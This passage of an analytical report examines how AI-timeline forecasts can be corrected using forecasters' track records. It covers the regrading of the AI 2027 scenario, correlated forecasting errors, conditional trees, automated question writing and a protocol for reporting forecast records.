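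The largest shortfall was in how much AI speeds up the companies' own software research. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that this speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the graders replied that revenue, at least, had since overtaken the scenario. The AI Futures Project also said its starting estimate of the speed-up had been too high because it wrote the scenario before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Its revised estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

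A forecast with the wrong starting point needs a different correction from one with the wrong speed. If events are moving at the forecast speed but nine months late, the takeoff should run from October 2027 to September 2028 and still last a year. Dividing its length by 0.65, which corrects for speed, stretches it to a year and a half.

The 65% also may not measure a forecasting error at all. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI 2027* that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians were later. Such forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates, which puts most of the probability after the most likely date. Suppose the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the median wait is 3.8 years. The most likely wait is then 2 years, and there is a 79% chance that the true wait will be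 longer. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who wrote a scenario around the most likely date should expect events to fall behind it. Using the 65% to stretch that forecaster's median would make the median too late.

Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted the stretched dates because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

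### Nine months later

The group soon moved its dates the other way. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by April Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

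In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, regraded the scenario and put the pace at 70% to 90%. A pace of 75% would bring the automated coder in mid-2027, and 60% in early 2028. They had changed the questions since the previous grading, dropping the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, and splitting the one about research speed-up into separate predictions for public and internal models. SWE-bench Verified was one of the mid-2025 benchmarks, so part of the apparent gain in pace may come from the change of questions. Their biggest miss was on public concern about AI. They wondered if they should have measured it differently, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before but the results of the survey they relied on had not changed.

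Then METR spent 11 weeks studying progress inside Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that METR used an internal metric called AECI, which combines many test results into one score. The score of Anthropic's models had been rising by about 15 points a year, but since October 2025 it had risen by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

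Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers, and they now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

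In February, the recalibration pushed the takeoff back, but by November the group had returned to roughly the original scenario's dates. Nobody can score either forecast yet. But the group's August model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Adjusting a forecast by a single ratio works only if events stay ahead of or behind the forecast in the same proportion, so it fails if AI research starts to speed itself up.

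The November evidence also has weaknesses. Most of the tests in the AECI score have clear goals and checkable answers, so this correction also relies heavily on benchmarks. 凤凰网 reports that METR concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but left the specific evidence out of its public report.

### The slowest part

Transformative AI may need many things at once, such as AI that can do research, robots that can do physical work, companies that reorganise around both, and governments that allow it. If all of these are necessary, transformative AI arrives only when the last one does. Suppose there are three necessary parts, expected in 3, 5 and 12 years, so transformative AI is 12 years away. Halving the first two waits to correct for past errors on benchmark questions reduces them to 1.5 and 2.5 years, but transformative AI is still 12 years away.

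Forecasters don't know which part will arrive last, but they can work out how much the timing of each one affects the expected date of transformative AI. If research ability has a 20% chance of arriving last, getting it a year sooner brings that date forward by at most a fifth of a year, or about ten weeks.

Nardo argues that how AI will go depends increasingly on politics, the economy and culture. Forecasters cannot extend a trend in benchmark scores to learn whether the United States and China will negotiate or race, whether job losses will cause a backlash, or whether tensions over Taiwan will interrupt the supply of chips. "AI 2027" had China bringing its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Correcting every technical date in the scenario would not fix that error.

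Since August, the AI Futures Project has also given its dates assuming that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Even perfectly corrected, those dates would not predict when the milestones will arrive if governments or companies slow AI progress.

The argument from the slowest part depends on all the parts being necessary. If software alone could transform the world, without robots or much cooperation from existing companies, the 12-year part would be unnecessary. Transformative AI would then be 5 years away, and halving the first two waits would halve that time. People who disagree about whether benchmark errors matter for transformative AI may really disagree about whether software alone is enough.

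### What fifty questions are worth

A large record seems to give a precise estimate of forecasters' bias, but AI questions share causes. Suppose there are *n* questions whose errors all have variance σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

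[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = (σ² / *n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

With *m* independent questions the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent questions the record is worth:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

For 50 questions with a correlation of 0.5, *m* is 50 / 25.5, or about 2. Another 50 questions of the same sort would add almost nothing, because *m* cannot exceed 1/ρ. If a typical error is 4 years, the average of 50 errors has a standard error of about 0.6 years when the errors are independent and 2.9 years when their correlation is 0.5. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the 50 questions are equivalent to about eight or nine independent ones.

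The true correlation between AI forecasting errors is uncertain and differs between question sets. It is probably high among benchmarks that depend on the same few models, and lower between, say, benchmark scores and public opinion.

Correlated questions are a good measure of how surprising a particular period was. A reviewer needs forecasts from several periods with different surprises to tell whether forecasters always expect too little or only missed an exceptional period.

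### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The results of the 2022 tournament give little reason to rely on the forecasters with the best records instead of shifting everyone's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and views on risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

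This is weak evidence that no relationship exists. Luck plays a large part in scores on 38 questions, which weakens any correlation between those scores and views on risk. If a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and views on risk would appear as about 0.1. With 169 participants, the standard error is about 0.08, so the analysis could easily miss it. The resolved questions also covered energy and weapons, not just AI, and a person's view of extinction risk is different from their view of when transformative AI will arrive.

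Epoch AI split respondents to the AI Digest survey by whether they expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 or only after that. Those who expected it later scored slightly better on the five benchmarks, with an average of +0.059 against −0.014, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39). A forecaster can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they consider benchmarks a poor measure of how close it is. Better benchmark forecasts would not settle, for example, the disagreement Epoch AI cites between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades.

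Short-run scoring can even reward the wrong habits. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, suggests that people who forecast short-term events learn that things change more slowly than they expect, which may be a bad rule over decades. He gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Someone who says 2% every year adds 0.0004 to their total Brier score in each quiet year, while someone who says 0% adds nothing. If the catastrophe comes in year 50, the first forecaster's total is 0.98 and the second's is 1.00. The better forecaster has the worse score until the catastrophe happens. Yearly forecasts of transformative AI have the same problem.

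Skill on one type of question doesn't always carry over to another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested systems from a year earlier on conditional questions, such as "if this happens, how likely is that?", they did significantly worse. The experts Alexander spoke to expect this gap to close gradually. The AI systems may have had trouble understanding conditionals that people don't have, so the result only raises the possibility that human forecasters' skill also fails to carry over.

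### When one cause speeds up every part

The argument for using the track record also starts from these shared causes. If cheaper computing power or automated research speeds up every part of transformative AI, it speeds up the slowest part too. For example, if three parts would have taken 3, 5 and 12 years, halving those times means transformative AI arrives in 6 years instead of 12.

Few causes would affect every stage equally. Suppose the 12-year part consists of six years of research followed by six years of building factories and training workers. If automation doubles the speed of research, the total falls to nine years. A forecast that halved all 12 years would be three years too early, and one that ignored the speed-up would be three years too late.

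Forecasters have also underestimated AI on measures that nobody designed to leave room for improvement, such as company revenue. Revenue is arguably closer to transformative AI than any benchmark, because it reflects what people will pay for. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, reports on Planned Obsolescence that her 2025 forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. Lowering her revenue forecast to correct for the benchmark errors would have made it worse.

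A forecaster who ignores the record in effect assumes that the errors on scored questions are unrelated to the error on transformative AI. If the forecaster has underestimated the pace of progress on both for the same reason, the forecast of transformative AI will remain too late.

A forecaster who has a model of how transformative AI will come about can use the record to replace the model's inputs as measurements come in, instead of applying a ratio to the final date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* does this for Cotra's 2020 forecast. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train human-level AI and how fast the available power was growing, after accounting for better algorithms, and arrived at a date in the 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

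Both had assumed that effective computing power (computing power adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) would grow 3.6-fold a year. In 2025 John Crox used Epoch AI data to put the growth at 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which had grown by 200% a year instead of the 30% in Cotra's forecast. With the new numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030.

The forecast date of human-level AI depends heavily on the assumed growth in effective computing power. As a rough calculation, if human-level AI needs 10¹² times the effective computing power available in 2020, the wait is 12 / log₁₀(*g*) years, where *g* is the yearly growth factor. The wait is about 22 years if *g* is 3.6 and 12 years if *g* is 10.7. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress raises *g* from 3.6 to about 8.3, which gives a wait of 13 years.

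The error in the input came partly from researchers' choice of which task to measure. Cotra relied mainly on a study of how much less computing power it took each year to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By 2020, AlexNet's task was easy, meaning researchers had already made most of the possible gains on it. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured rate of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones.

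The advantage of correcting inputs is that an error about algorithms changes only the parts of the forecast that depend on algorithms, but the rest of the model still has to be right. The 2030 date matches what many people in the field now believe, but nobody has been able to check it against an outcome. It is also easier to fix the worst input in hindsight than to find it beforehand, though Cotra had already named algorithmic progress as the component she had studied least.

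### Correcting by part of the error

A forecaster who thinks the record is somewhat relevant can apply part of the correction. Multiplying the wait by *r*^*w*, with *w* between 0 and 1, gives no correction at 0 and the full one at 1. Suppose errors are measured as logarithms of the ratio between actual and forecast waits, all have the same spread, and average zero as far as anyone knew beforehand. If *c* is the correlation between the error on transformative AI and the error on any scored question, the best choice of *w* is

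*w* = *nc* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

The table applies this to the 14-year forecast, for a record of 50 questions, a correlation of 0.5 among them, and a ratio of 0.5.

| Correlation with transformative AI (*c*) | Share of the correction (*w*) | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2033 |
| 0.25 | 49% | 2036 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 2038 |
| 0 | 0% | 2040 |

Shared errors make it hard to measure a lasting bias, but they help to predict the error on another forecast that shares them. The top row is therefore consistent with the point that 50 such questions are worth only two. Even in that row the forecaster remains very uncertain, with a standard deviation still 71% as large as before. How much the scored questions can correct a forecast of transformative AI depends almost entirely on *c*, which can't be estimated from the record because nobody has yet seen the error on any such forecast.

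Someone unsure of both the size and the direction of the error can widen the forecast instead of moving it. A forecast with a median of 2040 might put half its probability between 2036 and 2046. Widening that range to 2033–2054 raises the chance of an early date without shifting the whole forecast earlier. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised Cotra's model for being too narrow. The model used single values for important inputs such as algorithmic progress, and gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's median.

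In practice, forecasters often allow for unknown problems in only one direction. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead thought the group's model was too confident in giving an automated coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and lowered these to 60% and 80%. Lifland also chose later dates than the model gave, partly because a similar adjustment to an earlier model had seemed to work well. Both allowed for unknown delays, but the surprise three months later was a speed-up.

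Forecasters can also correct the same error twice. Todd writes that by the end of 2025 he had corrected the two mistakes behind his low forecasts, and that his later forecasts were more accurate. His errors from August 2025 are therefore a poor guide to his 2026 forecasts. If someone with a record of 0.5 has already cut a forecast from 14 years to 7, applying the ratio again gives 3.5 years. A recalibration should only use errors from forecasts made in the same way as the one being corrected.

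Kokotajlo avoided most of this problem in August. The group had three methods for dating the automated coder, based on time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue, and the grading of "AI 2027" was roughly consistent with all three. The grading led him to move the forecast only one month earlier. A small change was sensible because the grading used the same three measures and so was not independent evidence.

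### Is AI a forecasting anomaly?

Alexander calls AI "a forecasting anomaly", a field in which methods that work everywhere else seem to fail. He writes that the best human and AI forecasters have every year underestimated how fast AI advances. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and in November AI solved one by proving the Riemann hypothesis. He adds that some experts don't think AI forecasting has a problem at all.

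If AI is an anomaly, forecasters need a correction specific to AI that general forecasting skill won't provide. Otherwise, adjusting their forecasts would make good ones worse.

It is hard to tell from the 5% forecast whether forecasters systematically underestimate AI. Suppose the solution had a 5% chance if they were calibrated and a 50% chance if they underestimate AI. Someone who had considered these explanations equally plausible should now put 91% on underestimation, because it made the solution ten times as likely. But this is correct only if the question was chosen before anyone knew the answer. If calibrated forecasters gave 5% to each of 20 independent breakthroughs, there was a 64% chance that at least one would happen, and a critic could then cite it as evidence of underestimation.

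The wider record supports a weaker claim than Alexander's. Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores in several sets of questions, but they overestimated progress in robotics in the 2016 survey and, up to 2021, on Metaculus questions with short deadlines. They have also misjudged other technologies. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected far too much of climate technology.

Nardo thinks some forecasters did best on technical progress in AI, which is almost the reverse of Alexander's view. The two are mostly describing different people. Alexander means forecasters with strong general records, while Nardo means AI specialists who already expected rapid change. Both could be right if general forecasters tend to expect little change, even in AI, where trends have been unusually steep. The remedy would then be to teach them the trends, and a fixed correction to their forecasts would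 become wrong once they learned the trends.

### When reweighting by kind would work

Instead of using the average error in the whole record, a reviewer can calculate the average for each kind of question and weight it by how much that kind matters:

estimated error = Σ *v*ₖ*e*ₖ,

where *e*ₖ is the average error on scored questions of kind *k*, and *v*ₖ is that kind's share of the questions one wants to learn about. In the earlier list of 100 questions, 20 were about benchmarks, with events 2 years early, and 80 about other things, with events 1 year late. The weighted error is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 1 = +0.4 years, which is the true average, although the raw record showed events coming 1.14 years early.

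This worked because the invented list met conditions that real records may not:

- Every kind that matters has some scored questions. If 30 of the 80 other questions are about political change and none has a score, the average error is 0.1 + 0.3*u*, where *u* is the unknown error on those 30. If *u* could be anything from 3 years early to 3 years late, the average could be anything from 0.8 years early to 1 year late.
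- Within each kind, the scored questions have the same average error as the others. This fails if only the early arrivals have scores, for example.
- The reviewer has a reason for the weights that doesn't depend on the results. Choosing between 65% and 84% after seeing both lets a reviewer pick the preferred date.
- The errors are stable. The same kinds of forecaster must still be making the same mistakes, without having learned from them, and the pace of AI must not have changed in a way that makes old errors irrelevant.
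- Each heavily weighted kind has enough independent questions. In the example, only 4 of the 14 scored questions were about other things, but they get 80% of the weight. Even if all the errors are independent, the weighted average is only as precise as a plain average of about six questions.

A careful reviewer might come close to meeting these conditions for a set of future questions about AI products or benchmarks. The conditions are harder to meet for transformative AI, because people disagree about the weights and some of the most important kinds of questions have almost no scored examples.

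Transformative AI is also a single event, so the error in its forecast date can differ from the average error, even if that average is correct. Suppose it requires three parts, which are forecast to arrive in 3, 5 and 12 years and actually arrive in 1.5, 2.5 and 12. The parts are 1.3 years early on average, but transformative AI arrives exactly when forecast because it needs the last part.

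## How a more representative set of questions could be built

Nobody has a complete list of AI milestones to sample from, so researchers have tried to fix particular steps in turning an idea about the future into a scored forecast. Some have changed how people choose and write questions, and others how people determine the answers.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute tried starting from a distant outcome and working backwards. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each person first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. For each event, they estimated the risk of extinction if it occurred. The result is a conditional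 tree, a diagram whose branches show how the final probability depends on earlier events. The institute's staff turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions, so the experts didn't need to know how to write one.

To rank the questions, the researchers used value of information, which measures how much the answer to a question would change someone's forecast of the final outcome, averaged over the possible answers. Their version measures the uncertainty about an outcome with probability *u* by its entropy,

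*H*(*u*) = −*u* log *u* − (1 − *u*) log(1 − *u*),

which is zero when the forecaster is certain and highest at 50%. Suppose an event has probability *q*, and the forecaster would change *u* to *u*₁ if it happened and to *u*₀ if it did not. On average, learning the answer removes this share of the uncertainty:

[*H*(*u*) − *qH*(*u*₁) − (1 − *q*)*H*(*u*₀)] / *H*(*u*).

For example, suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1% and would raise it to 5% after an event that has a 10% chance of happening. Learning whether that event happens removes about 9% of the uncertainty about extinction. Learning whether a 1 in 1,000 event happens removes only about 3%, even if that event would raise the forecast to 50%.

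Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each of the 75 questions. The researchers used these ratings to choose a smaller set, on which the same people spent about 20 minutes per question. The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The table gives some of the average scores.

| Question | Source | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | Interviews | 6.34% |
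| AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel or housing (by 2030) | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (to 2030) | Interviews | 1.68% |
| A machine passes the Turing test in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor | Platforms | 0.27% |
| AI makes purchases on its own (by 2030) | Interviews | 0.02% |
| AI makes films | Platforms | 0.00% |

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (*p* = .025). Among those due from 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference between the two sets could be due to chance (*p* = .10).

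The ratio of nine depends heavily on one question, about AI shutting people out, which supplied about 40% of the total score of the seven interview questions due by 2030. That question owed much of its high average to one enthusiastic respondent. The study also compared interview questions that had mostly passed a screening for informativeness with platform questions chosen for their popularity. As a check, the researchers had included two interview questions drawn at random from the lower-ranked half, which scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the platform questions. Much of the interview questions' advantage may therefore come from the screening, which a platform could apply to its own questions.

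The scores also depend heavily on who gives them. The eight superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, while a separate group of 11 experts put it at 16.8%. The experts learned most from a question about whether AI that matches human abilities and reliably does what people intend will still not exist in 2070. It removed 14.7% of their uncertainty but only 0.37% of the superforecasters'. Many of the forecasters also struggled to make their conditional forecasts consistent. For example, someone who gives an event a 50% chance, and extinction a 4% chance if that event happens, can't put the overall risk of extinction at 1%, because those two figures imply at least 2%.

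Conditional trees improve the choice of topics. Harms from AI and the problem of making it do what people intend made up 40% of the topics in the interview questions, compared with 19% on the platforms. But the interviews have their own selection bias, because the institute found its experts through funders and personal contacts. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the risk of extinction above 10%, so their questions lean towards signs of danger.

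An informative set of questions can help a reviewer decide how much weight each question deserves, even though the set isn't representative. If a forecaster's beliefs are right, the error on an informative question is correlated with the error on the final outcome. In the example of the event with a 10% chance, the correlation is about 0.13. Correcting a distant forecast requires this kind of number, but here it comes from the forecaster's opinion instead of from past errors.

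Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only those whose condition comes true can be checked. In one LEAP wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to estimate the risk of various disasters under different scenarios of AI progress. If progress turns out to be rapid, the forecasts for slow progress can never be scored, so the record will show only how well people forecast disasters under rapid progress.

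### Several tests for one idea

Any single question can misrepresent a vague idea, so *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) proposes using a group of questions. The team, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which ran the forecasting site Foretell, began with three scenarios for 2025. These differed in how tense relations between the United States and China became and in how AI fared. *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020) describes how the team breaks each scenario into predictors and metrics. The metrics are trends with historical data, and forecasters predict where they will go next. If several metrics seem likely to depart from their past trends in the direction a scenario implies, that scenario becomes more plausible.

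A bundle of questions helps most when the questions fail for different reasons. Suppose each of five tests for "human-level AI" has a 30% chance of giving the wrong result. If the mistakes are independent, a majority of the five will be wrong only 16% of the time. If all five are language benchmarks that miss the same abilities, they will be wrong together, and the majority will still be wrong 30% of the time.

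CSET's *Crowd Performance Analysis* looked at the first 16 metric questions to resolve and found early signs that the crowd could tell when a trend was about to change. This is a small sample, and it tests only the forecasts of the metrics, not whether the metrics are good indicators of the scenarios.

A bundle of questions can measure a broad idea better than a single question does, but bundles favour things that somebody already counts, because a metric needs past data. Someone also has to decide how to weight the questions, ideally before forecasts come in. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, adds that bundles cost more and that some ideas, such as AI "disempowering humanity", stay ambiguous however many questions are in the bundle.

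### Automatic question writing

Language models can now write questions far more cheaply than people can. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the company FutureSearch. A model with web access drafts up to seven rough questions from each "seed", which is any text that suggests a topic, and another model adds precise rules. Other models rate whether each question is worth asking, whether its wording is clear and whether software could resolve it. The system keeps only questions with the top rating on all three, then removes duplicates.

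In autumn 2025 the researchers gave the system 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies as seeds. It drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499, all due by the end of the year.

An expert forecaster then resolved 100 of these by hand and found that three had no valid answer. From this sample, the researchers estimate that about 96% of the questions are verifiable and unambiguous, with a 95% interval of roughly 92% to 99%. The figure for Metaculus is about 92%, around the bottom of that interval, so the system may be no better than the site's human writers. Other forecasters read 149 of the questions and accepted 75%, rejecting 17% as trivial or uninteresting and 8% as flawed.

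The system has not been applied to AI progress. The researchers sorted the questions into 12 topics, including regulation, court cases, the war in Gaza and hurricanes, but none was about AI. They acknowledge that news articles lead to more questions about current affairs than about science or technology, and suggest AI development as a subject for future work.

The source material can also affect the direction of the errors. News articles often report plans, and the researchers noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out its plan within three months almost always resolved "no". Only 29% of all the questions resolved "yes", while the AI models that forecast them gave average probabilities of 37% to 42%. A similar system might produce a record in which forecasters expect too much if it generated questions from AI companies' announcements, or too little if it generated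 them from papers about new benchmarks.

The problem is worse when a system writes questions about past events, a method researchers often use to get scores quickly. The generator in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses only questions that a news article answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that the news mostly covers events that occurred and rarely mentions dull ones that didn't. If a company closes in the spring, for example, few articles will prompt a question about its autumn revenue, though that would have been a sensible question a year earlier. Nobody would have thought to ask some of the resulting questions in advance, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a certain block in Detroit.

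Newer systems use other sources and time horizons. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses questions with a 24-hour horizon, which rules out almost every slow change. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) starts from research papers and filters the questions partly by importance and by how neglected the topic is. That should produce more questions about science, but only about published work. A 2025 study by Wen and colleagues may come closest to covering AI progress. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) describes it as predicting the results of AI experiments without running them. Such forecasts cover research findings but not AI's effects on work or politics.

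A research team could build a more representative set by drawing topics from a complete list instead of from the news. For instance, it could pick 200 occupations from an official classification at random, so that each had the same chance of inclusion, and have the system write a question about AI's progress in each. The filters would still introduce bias, since they and the removal of duplicates discarded nearly nine in ten of FutureSearch's drafts. To measure this bias, the team could keep a random sample of the rejected drafts, repair their wording and pay people to resolve them. If forecasters made similar errors on the rejected and accepted questions, the filters would be adding little bias.

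Even a complete public list would miss what AI companies keep private. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* identifies companies' internal productivity figures and records of code changes as the most informative data on how much AI contributes to AI research. Outsiders can write questions about this data, but can't resolve those questions unless companies share it, perhaps through a trusted consortium. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, which shows that limited access is possible.

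### Asking again and asking about every date

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a LEAP question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. The question uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are level 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

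The organisers will never resolve this question, but the revisions still provide some evidence of bias. A forecaster who makes full use of what they know can't expect to raise a forecast later, because they would raise it now. In symbols, if *p*₁ is today's forecast, *p*₂ is next year's and *I*₁ is everything the forecaster knows today, then

E[*p*₂ | *I*₁] = *p*₁.

Over many periods, upward and downward revisions should therefore cancel out. If a group keeps revising upward year after year, its earlier forecasts were probably too low. The LEAP result is only weak evidence of this, because all the panelists were reacting to the same nine months of news. About a third of the panel's roughly 400 experts and superforecasters are also missing from the comparison.

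Repeating a question keeps question writers from always moving on to the newest benchmark. It can't correct a bad initial choice of question, and most repeated questions still take time to resolve. Forecasts that spread their probability over many dates shorten the wait.

Lehmann illustrates this with earthquakes. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chance of large earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. In 2019 a series of earthquakes, with magnitudes up to 7.1, struck an area where the survey had put the chance below 10%. Nobody can fairly score the 30-year forecasts before 2038. If the survey had given a probability for each year, reviewers could already score the years that have passed. Without those figures, they have to guess how the risk was spread over time. One guess is a constant yearly risk, which would turn a 10% chance over 30 years into about 3.8% over the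 first 11 years.

LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence comes close to this format. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that it exists. Assuming they do, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. Reviewers can check the first figure in 2040. They could start much earlier if the organisers also asked for the chance by fixed years such as 2028 and 2030, as AI Impacts does with some respondents.

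Distributions over dates let reviewers avoid the surprisingly-early bias, but they don't affect which events people ask about.

### Letting a panel decide

Some outcomes are too broad for any fixed test, but people may still recognise them afterwards. Murphy and colleagues therefore left LEAP's three scenarios to a panel vote in 2030. The predicted vote share for rapid progress was 23%, but the institute first reported this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

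The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, set out why a predicted vote share isn't a probability. Suppose a forecaster gives the rapid scenario probability *p*, and expects a share *a* of the panel to choose it if it happens and a share *b* if it doesn't. The expected share is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If *a* is 95% and *b* is 2%, an expected share of 23% means *p* is about 23%. But if the panel is likely to disagree, with *a* at 60% and *b* at 20%, the same expected share means *p* is only 7.5%. These calculations assume that forecasters report an average. If they report a median instead, someone who thinks rapid progress has a 40% chance, and that the vote will be nearly unanimous either way, would give an answer close to zero.

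Another critic pointed out that the institute had also dropped the words "best matching". Those words matter because someone who expects AI to make no progress would still have to choose the slow scenario, even though it describes considerable progress. The institute accepted both criticisms and corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected versions say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

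The correction fixed the description, but the original answers still can't be turned into probabilities. The 2026 question about general intelligence avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. The scenario question could do the same by asking how likely a majority is to choose "rapid".

A panel can resolve questions that would otherwise never get a score, but the result then depends on who is still on the panel and how they vote. Panelists who predicted many votes for "rapid" can slightly improve their own scores by voting for it. Sempere points out that rewards can also distort forecasts. If AI makes everyone immensely rich, a prize for having predicted it will be worth little, so forecasters have a reason to answer "no". Asking forecasters what another group will predict next year shortens the wait for a score but makes more work for the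 organisers.

### A protocol for reporting a track record

Reviewers can make an existing record much easier to interpret without writing any new questions:

1. Say who wrote the questions, when and why. *Long list of AI questions* gives reasons for some of its questions. One asks when AI will generate the designs behind at least 15% of American patents, partly because this would be an early sign that AI could design dangerous technology. If the writers left no reasons, say so. Also say who chose the forecasts under review, and whether they already knew the outcomes.

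2. List all the questions, including those without a score, and separate the pending ones from those that the organisers cancelled or found ambiguous. In the main result, follow Paleka and colleagues and count only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the date of the review. Then show how much the result would change if all the cancelled questions had resolved "yes", or all "no".

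3. Report the results by kind of question, using categories chosen before looking at the errors. For each kind, give the number of questions, the average forecast and the share of events that happened. Point out shared causes too, such as one new model that reached several milestones at once.

4. Name the outcome of interest and weight each kind of question by its relevance to that outcome. Choose the weights before calculating the errors, explain them, and publish the unweighted result as well. If an important kind has no scored questions, mark its error as unknown instead of giving its weight to the others.
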